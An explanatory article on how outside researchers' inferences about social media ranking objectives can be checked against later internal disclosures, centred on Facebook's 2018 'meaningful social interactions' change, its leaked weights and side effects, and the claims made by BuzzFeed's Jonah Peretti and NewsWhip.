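# Checking outside inferences about platform objectives against later internal disclosures

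## What does it mean to check an inference about a platform's objective?

Social media platforms such as Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and X (Twitter until 2023) use software to choose which posts each user sees and in what order. The companies publish little about what this software is designed to prioritize, so researchers, journalists and publishers have tried to infer it from outside by recording which posts appear in feeds and which do well. Usually nobody can check their conclusions, but in a few cases internal evidence later made this possible. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked a large set of company documents in 2021, and Twitter published much of its ranking code in March 2023.

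Most of the difficulty in checking an old claim against a new document is making sure that the two are about the same thing. Knowing how a feed works helps with this.

### How a ranked feed works

When a user opens the app, the system first gathers candidates, the posts it could show. In *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (2021), Lada, Wang and Yan, three Facebook managers, put the number at more than a thousand per person. A lightweight model cuts these to about 500, which heavier models then score. Twitter wrote in March 2023 that its system drew about 1,500 candidates from a pool of hundreds of millions. On average, half the posts in the finished timeline came from accounts the user followed and half from accounts the user didn't.

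Models trained on records of past behaviour then predict how likely the user is to like, reply to, reshare or take other actions on each candidate post. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan summarises the task as working out how similar users engaged with similar posts. Twitter's 2023 model produced ten such probabilities per post. Meta says on its transparency pages that Facebook's Feed ranking uses over 100 prediction models.

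The predictions often disagree. Lada and colleagues imagine a user called Juan, who is more likely to like a friend's running video than an article about the Milky Way, but more likely to comment on the article. Something has to settle which goes on top, and that is the job of the ranking formula:

score = Σ (weight × predicted probability)

or, with every part written out,

score(u, i) = Σₐ wₐ × P(a | u, i)

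Here u is the user and i is the post. The letter a stands for an action, such as a like or a reply, and Σ means that we add up the results for all the actions the platform counts. P(a | u, i) is the model's estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that user u takes action a on post i if the post appears in the feed. The weight wₐ is the number by which the formula multiplies that probability. It can be negative, for instance for hiding a post. People at the company choose the weights, while the probabilities come out of the trained models. (Video services may predict a quantity instead of a probability. YouTube, on Narayanan's account, ranks by expected watch time.)

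An invented example with two posts and three actions:

| Action | Weight | Holiday photo: probability | Parking dispute: probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 2% | 0.5% |
| Reply | 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Reshare | 5 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| **Score** | | **0.035** | **0.040** |

The dispute narrowly ranks first because of the replies. If the company cuts the weight on replies from 10 to 5, the photo ranks first, with 0.030 to the dispute's 0.025, even though the users and their predicted behaviour haven't changed.

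After posts are scored, filters remove some of them and multipliers raise or lower the scores of others. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) audited the code that X released in 2025 and followed one reply through the system to a viewer who didn't follow its author. Two multipliers applied, one for posts from outside the viewer's network and one for replies. With the code's default values of 0.75 each, the reply kept 0.5625 of its score. A separate rule drops any post older than 48 hours. Facebook's last pass, as Lada and colleagues describe it, spaces posts out so that Juan doesn't get several videos in a row. Advertisements are added after that.

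xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm*, the guide that accompanied X's newer code in January 2026, still follows this template. It describes the final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagement, although a single large neural network adapted from the Grok chatbot now makes the predictions.

### Five things people call "the objective"

A claim about what a platform "optimises for" could refer to any of these:

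- The company goal. Lada and colleagues call it long-term value for users, which Facebook gauges partly by surveys that ask whether a post was worth their time. Narayanan's list is less flattering and starts with ad revenue. Either way, he argues, a goal like this is no use to software that has to pick a post for one person at one moment, since nobody can measure what that one choice does to revenue or happiness a year later. Engagement serves as a stand-in because every post produces some feedback right away.
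- The metric by which managers judge a ranking team. Teams typically try a change on a random subset of users and compare, say, how many of them open the app on a given day. The metric can come apart from the goal. Narayanan reports that Facebook found that more notifications increased engagement in the short term and had the opposite effect over a year, so a team that answered only for the short-term figure would have had every reason to send more.
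- The weights in the ranking formula.
- What the trained models have learned. No one writes this down. Some Netflix users complained that the service seemed to match thumbnails to their race, and Netflix answered that it doesn't ask users for their race. As Narayanan points out, both can be true, because viewing history is enough for a model to pick up something very close to race.
- The exposure that results, meaning what people actually see. This depends on the score but also on what others post and reshare.

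People most often skip the step from score to exposure. Narayanan simulated a post spreading through a network and made users less likely to see it. Reducing that likelihood by 10% made almost no difference to the post's reach, but reducing it by 20% cut its reach tenfold. This is a toy model, and he says the particular numbers don't matter, but it is a good reason not to read a score multiplier as a change in audience. He makes the same point about a real case in a second piece for the Knight First Amendment Institute, on Twitter's code release. The code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, but the gain in reach could have been smaller or larger than that.

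A change in the formula does not imply a change in the goal either. Until 2012 YouTube ranked videos by how likely people were to click on them, which led to widespread clickbait thumbnails. It then switched to watch time. Its managers presumably wanted much the same thing before and after.

Critics might claim that "the platform promotes quarrels". For the invented platform in the table, the answer depends on the level the claim describes. Suppose its managers believe, and have written to each other, that quarrels drive people away. The claim is then false about the company goal. Suppose they also judge the ranking team by replies per user. Quarrels raise that number, but so does a good thread about sourdough, so the claim is at best half true about the team's target. The weights contain no entry for quarrelling, and a reply counts 10 whether it is a recipe or an insult. The claim is true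 of the models, which have learned that disputes draw replies and give the parking post three times the photo's probability of getting one.

Either post could appear higher in the feed. With the current scores, the dispute appears above the photo. If the company also runs a classifier that halves the score of hostile posts, the dispute's score drops to 0.020 and it appears below the photo, even though the goal, metric, weights and models are unchanged.

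Neither a leaked email about the managers' intentions nor a leaked study of the prediction models would settle the critic's original claim, because it doesn't specify a level. The email would seem to refute the critic and the study to vindicate them. A fair amount of public argument about algorithms seems to have this ambiguity.

### What outsiders can observe

*Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025) follows Metaxa and colleagues in defining an algorithm audit as repeatedly feeding an algorithm inputs and observing its outputs to draw inferences about its hidden workings. Bandy (2021), in *Problematic Machine Behavior*, reviewed 62 such studies and sorted them with a scheme from Sandvig and colleagues: reading the code, scraping, sock puppets, "carrier puppets" (fake accounts whose actions can affect real users) and crowdsourcing. Only 8 of the 62 dealt with recommendation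 algorithms, while 25 dealt with search engines, the most common subject. Reading the code has remained very rare. Bekavac and Mayer cite a 2025 review of 176 audits in which only one study, of news apps, had inspected source code.

Sock-puppet audits use accounts that the researchers run themselves. Meßmer and Degeling (2023), in *Auditing Recommender Systems*, note that researchers need no cooperation from the platform and control exactly what each account does. Researchers typically run the accounts in pairs. To test whether liking a video changes what comes next, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, compared the feed of an account that liked videos on a chosen topic with the feed of a twin that did not. They also ran pairs that behaved identically, to measure how much two feeds differ by chance. The main weakness is that researchers have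 to decide how the accounts behave, and real people behave less regularly. Some platforms may also detect the accounts and treat them differently, and most forbid them in their terms of service.

In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) tried to make sock-puppet accounts more realistic by letting a language model with a fixed persona decide what each account would like or follow. They ran 1,120 accounts on X in the weeks after the 2024 US presidential election and found more toxic, polarising and right-leaning content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. The design supports this as a claim about what accounts like these are shown. The result is not evidence that anyone at X put a weight on toxicity, and it can't separate the effect of the ranking weights from the effect of what X's models had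 learned.

Data-donation audits record volunteers' feeds through a browser extension or from the personal data file that European law lets users request. Their great advantage is that they capture real behaviour, but the researcher can't hold anything constant. If two volunteers see different things, the cause could be their age, their friends, or what they clicked on over the years.

Scraping collects posts in bulk, from public pages or through a platform's data interface. Researchers can see which posts got likes and replies, but often not how many people were shown them. Mosnar and colleagues argue that, for a personalised feed, researchers can use this kind of data to study the platform's content but not the algorithm's behaviour. One exception is Reddit's r/popular, which *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* followed for 11 months. It is a trending feed available to everyone,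 so researchers can study the order of its posts without sock-puppet accounts.

User-side experiments recruit real people and randomly vary their feeds, for example with a browser tool that alters the feed or by having participants alternate between two versions of it. They come closest to measuring how a feed affects its readers. Some of these experiments need the company's help. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) describes one in which Guess and colleagues switched Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed during the 2020 US election.

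All four methods measure exposure, or the engagement that follows from it. Bekavac and Mayer say that outside methods can show that a system behaves in a certain way, but not why. That may be slightly too strong, since comparing a well-designed pair of puppet accounts does show that liking a video causes a change in the feed. But inferring the weights from that change takes extra assumptions, partly because many different sets of weights produce the same order of posts.

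### What disclosures contain

Internal evidence has the opposite problem. It tends to be informative about intentions and machinery and thin on what people ended up seeing.

| Disclosure | What it mostly covers | What tends to be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked memo or presentation | Company goal, team metrics, sometimes weights | Whether and for how long the plan was live |
| Published formula | Weights on one date | Trained models, exposure |
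| Released code | Stages of the feed, predicted actions, multipliers | Trained models and often the live weights |
| Published internal experiment | Exposure, effects on users | Which part of the system caused the effect |
| Court evidence or insider's statement | Goals, the existence of a signal or rule | Numbers and dates |

Released code can omit parts of a ranking system. Narayanan notes that Twitter's code didn't include its formula. The company changed the weights so often that it kept them outside the code and had to publish them separately. The release also left out the models, since including them would have exposed users' data.

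Published internal experiments are the natural comparison for most outside audits, because both measure exposure. Platforms are better placed to run these experiments, since they can keep a random holdback group on an older or simpler feed and compare it with users on the current one. But they seldom publish the results. In early 2023, Narayanan knew of only two published studies in which a major platform had examined the effects of its own algorithm.

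A company's ordinary public explanations, such as the one by Lada and colleagues, are separate from internal disclosures because outsiders could read them all along. This difference matters for the last question below.

### When a comparison counts

Four questions decide whether a disclosure can confirm or refute an outside claim.

1. Did the claim come before the disclosure? Anyone who wrote about Twitter's ranking after March 2023 could simply have read the formula. Later studies can still be good research. They are just not predictions.

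2. Do both concern the same period? Mosnar and colleagues reran earlier TikTok audits in January and February 2025, more than three and a half years after the oldest of them. That one, by Boeker and Urman, had found that following an account influenced the feed most. In the rerun, watch time did. It would be tempting to conclude that TikTok changed its system, and perhaps it did, but the new team had also altered the set-up, and they found that the choice of evaluation metric alone could reverse a result. Either way, a document from 2025 would be a poor check on a claim from 2021. Formulas can go stale much faster than that. Narayanan noticed that Twitter had already updated its published weights once by the time he wrote about them. When X released new code on 20 January 2026, PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reported a promise from Elon Musk, its owner, to repeat the exercise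 every four weeks.

3. Do both concern the same level? A finding that angry posts get more exposure is no more refuted by a memo about kindness than it is proved by a large weight on replies. Where the levels differ, the disclosure may make a claim more or less plausible, and it is worth saying so, but this is weaker than a check.

4. Could the auditor already have known the answer? In April 2018 Mosseri (2018), in *News Feed Ranking in Three Minutes Flat*, told the public that Facebook's ranking used predictions such as how likely a user was to comment on a story. He ran News Feed at the time. An auditor who "discovered" in 2019 that Facebook predicts comments would have been correct and would deserve very little credit. Some claims are also safe bets without any announcement, because the large platforms' systems resemble one another so closely. "It ranks by predicted engagement" would have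 been a good guess about almost any of them. A claim that one action counts for more than another is a much better test, since it could easily have been wrong.

A check has three possible verdicts. A claim is *borne out* if a disclosure about the same level and period shows what the claim asserted, and *contradicted* if such a disclosure shows otherwise. It is *untestable* if no disclosure covers the right level and period, or if the claim is worded too loosely to tell what would count against it, as with the quarrels. Many claims have several parts, which can get different verdicts. For example, an author may be right that a platform favours replies but wrong about how much.

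The fourth question affects what we should conclude from the verdict, but not the verdict itself. If a claim repeats public knowledge, confirming it doesn't show whether outside inference works. A confirmed claim may also have been lucky, since a weak method sometimes gives a true answer. Many claims classed as "untestable" may well be true.

We can't use these verdicts to estimate how often outsiders are right, because the cases are few, come mostly from Facebook and Twitter, and are far from a random sample. Leaks happen when an insider is worried enough to take documents, so they probably over-represent cases where critics had a point. Voluntary releases plausibly under-represent such cases, since the company chooses what to publish and when. We don't know how large either bias is, and for most platforms and most years there is no disclosure to check an inference against.

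## What did the leaked documents show about Facebook's 2018 ranking change?

On 11 January 2018 Facebook announced that its News Feed would favour posts that got people talking to each other. Mosseri explained in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the feed already took account of how many people reacted to, commented on or shared a post. Facebook would now also predict which posts a user might want to discuss with friends, and show those higher up. His examples included a friend asking for advice and a news article that prompts a lot of discussion. Posts from friends and family would take priority over public content. Pages (the accounts of publishers, businesses and public figures) might lose reach, especially if people rarely reacted to or commented on their posts.

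Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said the reason for the change was users' well-being. Facebook had discussed the research on well-being a month earlier in a public post, *Hard Questions* (2017). Hagey and Horwitz's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, published in the Wall Street Journal in September 2021, was the first article to report what Haugen's documents contained about the change. It quotes Zuckerberg as expecting people to spend less time on Facebook and some measures of engagement to fall.

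In February 2018 the head of News Feed told a conference that the new metric was "definitely evolving". He said it was about interactions between two people, not between a person and a publisher or business, Inverse reported. So an attentive outsider could already know that comments, reactions and shares helped a post, and that Facebook cared who made them. The company had not announced the weights and had said much less about a second motive for the change.

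### Falling engagement in 2017

Comments, likes and reshares on Facebook declined through 2017, according to the internal memos that Hagey and Horwitz read. "Original broadcast" posts, the company's term for the text and photos that users post about their own lives, had been declining for years despite Facebook's attempts to stop it. Staff worried that users might eventually leave altogether. A data scientist wrote in 2020 that the teams studying the decline "never really figured out" its cause, though they came to think that the amount of video and other professional content probably contributed.

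The documents show that Facebook made the change partly to revive engagement, by bringing comments back and getting people to post again. Zuckerberg's public account played down this goal, though his warning was compatible with it, since he said only that *some* measures would fall. The documents don't establish that the talk of well-being was a cover story. In an internal training video, an employee cited both an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video and the likelihood that people would leave an app that was bad for them.

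### How the points worked

Facebook put together the first version of MSI in little more than a month. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz's CNN Business report on the leaked files, describes an internal note of 21 December 2017 in which staff asked how they could rigorously decide, in so little time, how much a like should count relative to a comment.

Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five of its largest countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Respondents cared more about who the other person was than about the type of interaction. Many also placed little value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as something between the sharer and the sharer's friends.

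The weights came only partly from the survey, which, according to the note, "helped validate" and "fine tune" what the company's data scientists had found by other means. They had looked at experiments in which some posts received slightly more likes and others slightly more comments, and used the results to predict how many new original posts people would write after getting each kind of feedback. So the scale of meaningfulness rested partly on how well an interaction got people to post again. This was sensible to measure for a company short of original posts, but it differs from what most people would mean by "meaningful". Jenna Burrell of Data & Society, a research institute, told Metz that the research looked quite limited, because the note doesn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments.

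The authors settled on these weights for the first half of 2018:

- 1 point for a like
- 5 points for a reaction emoji ("love", "haha", "wow", "sad" or "angry") or for a reshare with no added text
- 15 points for an RSVP to an event
- 30 points for a "significant" comment, message or reshare

A comment was significant if it had at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. Messages and reshares could also qualify by including a photo or video. Shorter comments earned less. According to Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, a Washington Post article on the same documents, even a comment consisting of a single full stop counted 15 until late 2020. (Hagey and Horwitz give different values for events, 5 for a reply to an invitation and 30 for an RSVP. Perhaps the reporters saw different versions of the scale.)

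Facebook could then multiply the total by a number based on how close the two people were. This number was 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

In an invented example, friends respond to a photo of a new baby, while strangers argue under a news story about a school closure. The friends' responses count in full, which is an assumption.

| Interaction | Points each | Baby photo (friends) | School closure (strangers) |
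|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 1 | 40 likes = 40 | 20 likes = 20 |
| Emoji reactions | 5 | 10 "love" = 50 | 30 "angry" = 150 |
| Significant comments | 30 | 6 comments = 180 | 20 comments = 600 |
| Subtotal | | 270 | 770 |
| Closeness multiplier | | × 1 | × 0.3 |
| **MSI** | | **270** | **231** |

The baby photo scores slightly higher than the school closure story, which has 231 points. Each significant comment from a stranger still adds 9 points, so five more would put the story ahead with 276. The discount for strangers lowers the story's score, but a public post can attract many more strangers than a family photo can attract friends. If Facebook counted angry reactions as zero, the story would lose 45 points, far fewer than the 180 it gets from comments.

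These points are a metric that counts interactions that have already taken place, and Hagey and Horwitz describe them as a way of measuring the change's success. The ranking formula uses predictions instead. The metric and the formula were evidently close, since Merrill and Oremus report the same five-to-one ratio between emoji reactions and likes in the ranking system. But the formula must have had other components or a different scale, because the average post scored a few hundred, and probabilities of at most 1 multiplied by the weights listed above couldn't add up to that. One known component was a weight of as much as 600 for live video, which Facebook wanted to encourage.

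### Downstream MSI

Facebook also ranked posts using a prediction that employees called downstream MSI. A model estimated how likely people were to comment on a post or share it as it passed down a chain of reshares. These interactions could involve people the user had never met. The higher the estimate, the more likely the post was to appear in the user's feed.

Suppose a user called Ana has a 1% chance of resharing a post, and her reshare would collect 300 points from her friends and their friends. The expected downstream value is 0.01 × 300 = 3 points. If she has a 2% chance of writing a significant comment, worth 30 points, the expected value of that comment is only 0.02 × 30 = 0.6 points. This is the simplest way to do the calculation, as the reporting on the documents doesn't include Facebook's actual equation. With numbers like these, the post would rank high for Ana mainly because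 of what other people were likely to do with it, so a post that spreads easily has a big advantage over one that would interest only her. Nothing in the public announcement suggested that she would see posts for the sake of people further down the chain.

### How the weights changed

Facebook revised the weights several times. The table gives the values that Metz and Merrill and Oremus report, with a like always worth 1.

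| Date | Emoji reactions | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | |
| First half of 2018 | 5 | Plain reshare 5, significant comment 30 |
| Later in 2018 | 4 | |
| 2020 | 1.5 | |
| Autumn 2020 | "Angry" 0, "love" 2 | Single-character comments cut from 15 to 0 |
| January 2021 | "Angry" still 0 | Live video capped at 60, after reaching up to 600 |

The timing of the autumn change is a little uncertain. Merrill and Oremus date it to September, while Metz describes an internal post of 15 September that planned it for about 1 October. Reports also differ on whether "sad" went to 1 or 2.

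Facebook told the news site Mashable in 2017 that it weighted reactions "a little more than likes", but the actual weight was five times that of a like. This is probably the clearest case in the record of a public statement misdescribing a weight.

One employee anticipated the problem and asked, in a message that Nieman Lab (2021) quotes, whether counting each reaction as five likes would fill the feed with more controversial than agreeable content. A colleague replied that it was possible. In 2019 the company's data scientists found that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on several kinds of problematic post, including toxic political posts and misinformation about politics and health. That April Facebook introduced a mechanism to demote posts with a disproportionate share of angry reactions, though Merrill and Oremus say it is unclear from the documents where the company used it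 or what effect it had.

By July 2019, staff were circulating a proposal to cut the value of several reactions to that of a like or to zero. "Angry", "wow" and "haha" appeared more often on toxic content and misinformation. Facebook dropped the plan at the last minute. A staffer later explained that "the voice of caution won out", meaning that the company preferred not to value some emotions more than others. Public relations played some part when Facebook cut "angry" to zero a year later. Metz quotes a July 2020 document whose authors chose between 0 and 0.5 after asking the communications team which would be easier to defend externally.

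After the cut, company data scientists found that users got less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, and were just as active. Merrill and Oremus conclude that there had never been a trade-off. This is plausible, but they give no effect sizes, and Facebook changed other weights at the same time, so some of the improvement could have come from no longer counting comments like "yes" and ".". The finding also concerns a late step, because Facebook had already reduced the weight from 5 to 1.5.

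Angry reactions were rare compared with likes, which helps explain why activity held up. A 2020 document listed 429 million angry reactions a week and 63 billion likes. At a weight of 1.5, a week's angry reactions counted as much as about 640 million likes, or 1% of the likes people gave. Removing that weight could hardly have reduced overall activity much, but it could still have greatly affected a post that drew few other reactions.

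Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* rightly objects that the Post's headline about five points for anger makes it sound as if Facebook had singled anger out. Until late 2020, a "love" reaction added as much to a post's score as an "angry" one, and Facebook users clicked "love" about 25 times as often. The documents show that Facebook gave the same bonus to every strong reaction, was warned about the consequences, and took more than two years after MSI's launch to remove the bonus for anger.

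### What staff found about side effects

MSI worked at first by the company's own measures. Metz describes an internal note of 6 November 2019, according to which MSI increased likes and comments between users, daily use, revenue and the time people spent looking at their feeds during 2018. Hagey and Horwitz, citing tests from August 2018, report that MSI only slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved daily use, while time on the platform went down. The two accounts of time spent may conflict, or one may refer to the News Feed and the other to Facebook as a whole.

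The benefits weren't universal and didn't last. In April 2018 Facebook found that MSI was reducing the number of people in India who used its Android app each day. By the end of September it had identified 11 countries where it balanced MSI with more recommended video. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI was no longer an effective way to increase the number of sessions, and that better ranking of public content would do more. A year earlier, the company had told the public that it would show less public content.

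Staff also looked at what MSI did to the feed itself. The evidence they gathered varied a good deal in strength.

Hagey and Horwitz report that Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018 and found that many thought the quality of their feeds had declined. According to the memos, users also found content from close connections more meaningful, and that content was more trustworthy. But Hagey and Horwitz say the emphasis on reshares and comments outweighed those benefits.

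"Does Facebook reward outrage?", a research memo from November 2018, found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the posts containing them drew more negative comments. The same pattern held for 13 other popular publishers and sites. An upsetting story might get both clicks and angry comments under any ranking system, so this correlation doesn't show how much of the pattern was due to MSI. The author was more concerned with the incentive, and warned that some publishers would exploit it at the expense of their audience's well-being.

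In April 2019 two researchers reported what European political parties had told the company. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the ranking change had caused its posts to go from half negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties said harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. These are the parties' own estimates and explanations, and a party that has become more negative has a reason to blame Facebook. But the parties were also admitting to something unflattering, and the researchers took their accounts seriously enough to report them.

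In other memos, researchers wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent" among reshares. A team of data scientists also told colleagues that the company's approach had had unhealthy effects on news and politics. The reshare finding is the most direct link in the record between a term in the formula and harmful content. If harmful posts make up an unusually large share of reshares, a system that favours reshares will tend to show more of them, although the published accounts don't include an estimate of how many more.

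A technical fault also made harmful posts harder to demote. When Facebook's models classified a post as harmful, the company usually cut the post's score, often by half. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit. Merrill and Oremus report that a few posts scored as high as a billion, so halving their scores still left them at the top of the feed.

Facebook's researchers also ran test accounts, much as outside auditors do. In the House January 6th Committee's *Continued Interview of Frances Haugen* (2021), Haugen described studies in which a researcher set up an account with no friends and fairly mainstream interests, then clicked on whatever Facebook offered. In one study, "Carol's Journey to QAnon", Facebook recommended content about the QAnon conspiracy theory in less than a week. Haugen expected this to continue as long as MSI and downstream MSI were core parts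 of the ranking. Her interpretation may be right, but she was largely describing recommendations of groups and pages, and the set-up doesn't isolate the effect of MSI.

### Attempts to limit reshares

Several employees wanted to weaken the part of the system that rewarded long chains of reshares. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed reducing the spread of "deep reshares", reshared posts that reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. Colleagues later tested reducing the role of downstream MSI for civic and health content. In early tests this cut the spread of false posts, and Facebook made the change for those two categories in the spring of 2020.

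The integrity team, which worked to improve the quality and trustworthiness of content, then asked to go further. Anna Stepanov, who led the work, described a meeting with Zuckerberg in an April 2020 memo. She wrote that he was open to testing a broader change, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." MSI had started as a way to measure progress towards the company goal. By then managers were also requiring that proposals unrelated to friends and family, such as one to reduce misinformation, not reduce MSI.

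Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal announcement, contains a plan to test the broader change along with two others. It has a March date but no year. Since its authors treat the change to civic and health content as already made, 2021 seems more likely than 2020. They belonged to a team that worked on societal violence, and they wanted to know which of three measures would do most to reduce inflammatory content in a crisis:

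- a speed limit that slows posts moving quickly down a chain of reshares
- a demotion for posts at a depth of two or more reshares
- the removal of downstream MSI from the ranking of all content

The team planned to run the experiment for a month in most of the countries Facebook considered most at risk, excluding the United States. The three test conditions would cover 3% of users and a control group another 1%. The team would measure inflammatory content, misinformation and "essential content", as well as MSI and the number of sessions.

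None of the three measures depends on what a post says. The authors preferred this because Facebook's fact-checking and automated classifiers had gaps in many of these countries, and because a general limit on virality was easier to defend than a judgement on a particular post. A colleague asked whether the evidence linking reshare depth to misinformation and inflammatory content came only from the United States. The reply was that Facebook had already introduced depth demotions in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia and seen them work, and that the experiment would provide more robust data. The announcement is a plan and contains no results, but it shows that staff regarded downstream MSI as a cause of harmful virality and thought its removal worth testing alongside direct limits on reshares.

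In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely someone was to comment on or share political content. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told Hagey and Horwitz that the downsides of relying on engagement had come to outweigh the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics.

### Facebook's reply

Facebook defended MSI. Dani Lever, a spokesperson, told Merrill and Oremus that its goal was to prioritise posts that inspire interactions, "particularly conversations, between family and friends". Another spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was not a "sea change", because ranking had already taken likes, comments and shares into account. She added that Facebook had run three tests on subsets of users before the launch, and that it continually updated the formula in response to research and feedback.

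The documents support much of this. The formula changed repeatedly, and the revisions went well beyond the emoji weights. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, list internal notes on filtering bullying and engagement bait out of the MSI metric, on the value of stickers in comments, and on surveying a holdback group from 2018. There was also research behind the launch, although Ethan Zuckerman of the University of Massachusetts at Amherst told Metz that a change of this kind needed "thousands of different ways of testing it". But Facebook was slow to correct the weight of angry reactions. Staff proposed reducing it in 2019, and Facebook kept all the emoji equal until the autumn of 2020.

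In *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, a memo sent to staff shortly before Haugen appeared on *60 Minutes* in October 2021, Facebook conceded that the change had made people more likely to see posts by a "rogue uncle" with extreme views. It argued that ranking on one platform cannot explain polarisation across a whole society, which in the United States began decades before social media. That may well be true, but the staff had made narrower claims in the internal memos. They claimed that MSI gave publishers and parties a reason to post angrier material, and that its weight on reshares helped harmful posts spread. Either could happen even in a country where polarisation was falling.

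Facebook also disputed the evidence. Monika Bickert, its head of global policy management, denied that it had put engagement ahead of safety, and the company tweeted that a "curated selection" from millions of documents could not support fair conclusions about it, as Fortune (2021) reported. The complaint about selection has some merit as an objection to broad judgements of the managers' priorities, since other documents might show them choosing differently. It matters much less for the weights, because Facebook didn't dispute their values in its replies to the reporters.

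## What had outsiders concluded about Facebook's ranking, and were they right?

Outsiders had been drawing conclusions about Facebook's ranking for more than three years when Hagey and Horwitz described the leaked documents on MSI in September 2021. They relied on traffic figures, counts of likes and comments, and the performance of individual pages. They were mostly right about which kinds of post the 2018 change helped, but much less reliable about how many people saw those posts and what Facebook intended.

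### Jonah Peretti's email

In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the new ranking favoured divisive posts. The email became public only because Hagey and Horwitz read internal documents that quoted it. Peretti relied on BuzzFeed's own numbers and on what he had seen of other publishers' posts. His main example was a BuzzFeed list of things that white people are "guilty of saying". It drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. News videos and articles about self-care or animals struggled to reach an audience. He concluded that MSI ranking didn't reward content that led to meaningful interactions, and that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform".

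The leaked points show how such a post could do well. If all 16,000 comments were between strangers and long enough to be "significant", they were worth 16,000 × 30 × 0.3 = 144,000 points. The same number of likes between strangers would have earned 4,800. Long comments earned the same points whether they were insults or replies from people who had enjoyed the article.

Facebook's internal memos bear out Peretti's claim that the change rewarded posts that start arguments. Facebook had already announced that it would favour discussion, so he deserves credit for noticing what kind of discussion it favoured in practice. The data scientists who warned of unhealthy side effects were not an independent check on his claim, because their memo cited his complaints. The November 2018 memo on negative comments and clicks is better evidence, although it too began with BuzzFeed's links.

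Peretti also had a stake in the matter. BuzzFeed's traffic was 13% lower in the first half of 2018 than in the previous six months, according to the data firm Comscore. His word "disproportionately" implies a comparison with how such posts did before the change, but the published parts of the email don't include one.

### The NewsWhip report

NewsWhip, a company that tracks how stories perform on social media, published a report in March 2019 on Facebook's first year under the new ranking. It compared engagement in early 2019 (1 January to 10 March, according to HuffPost) with the same weeks in previous years. Part of the analysis covered about 27 million web articles, according to HubSpot (2019).

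*The state of Facebook publishing in 2019* (Nicholson, 2019) gives the company's own summary. Weekly engagement was consistently at least 50% higher than in 2018, though the number of posts was roughly the same. Of the top 100 stories, 36 were about politics, 17 were quirky items about animals or parenting, and 11 were about deaths. "Angry" was the most common reaction to political content, and Fox News drew nearly twice as many angry reactions as any other publisher.

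The best-known account of the report is Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook's big algorithm change has spurred an angry* (2019). In the headline, Nieman Lab blamed the ranking change for an angry News Feed dominated by Fox News. The article said the change had pushed up stories on abortion, religion and guns, but also that such stories might have risen without the algorithm. NewsWhip was more careful and, according to The Daily Dot, did not want to "speculate" about why engagement had grown. Five months earlier, NewsWhip had published a milder analysis, which The Drum's *NewsWhip study downplays fears Facebook algorithm change will kill publishers* (2018) summarised as showing that publishers had adapted to news falling from 5% to 4% of the feed.

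NewsWhip's counts can't separate the effect of the ranking from everything else that happened between 2017 and 2019. Engagement with articles fell in 2018, the first year of MSI, and recovered only in 2019. The fall fits Facebook's promise to show less from publishers, but the recovery needs further explanation. NewsWhip suggested that people may have been sharing more of the articles they liked with friends.

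Posts that draw angry reactions aren't always inflammatory. NewsWhip found many angry reactions to non-political stories about animals rescued from cruel owners. The most-shared story of early 2019 was a 121-word item about a sex offender who might be near Waco, Texas. Its headline included the words "In Our Area", and Nieman Lab suspected that many people shared it because they thought it meant their own area.

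Facebook's internal documents support the claim that the change helped divisive stories. In early 2019 the weights still favoured comments and emoji reactions over likes, and Facebook's staff were reporting the same side effect internally. The published accounts of the documents don't estimate how much the change contributed, so the size of its effect can't be tested. The claim that Fox News dominated the News Feed is about reach, but NewsWhip had measured engagement.

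### Three claims about anger

In public arguments about Facebook, people often merged three claims: that angry posts did well, that the formula gave anger extra points, and that Facebook meant to promote anger.

The documents support the claim that angry posts got more comments, reactions and often clicks. Peretti, the European parties and Facebook's own data scientists all described this, though none gave a good measure of how many more people saw such posts. Outside figures are hard to interpret. Hagey and Horwitz cite research by the firm Constella Intelligence, which found 43% more insults and threats on Spanish public pages about social and political debate over the 15 months after the Catalan clashes of autumn 2017. The national crisis at the start of that period could explain much of the increase.

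The formula did give the "angry" reaction extra points, but for most of the period no more than it gave "love" or "haha". Peretti and NewsWhip had noticed the outcome without identifying this bonus. An outsider who saw only that angry posts were popular could not tell whether the emoji, the comments underneath or the users' own tastes were responsible.

The documents, as reporters have described them, record engagement and well-being as Facebook's motives, and don't show that it meant to promote anger. James Barnes, who left the company in 2019, told Hagey and Horwitz that the platform had become so complex that Facebook didn't understand how the change might backfire. The documents do support the lesser charge that managers had evidence of the side effect by 2019 and were slow to act on it, which critics may reasonably consider nearly as bad.

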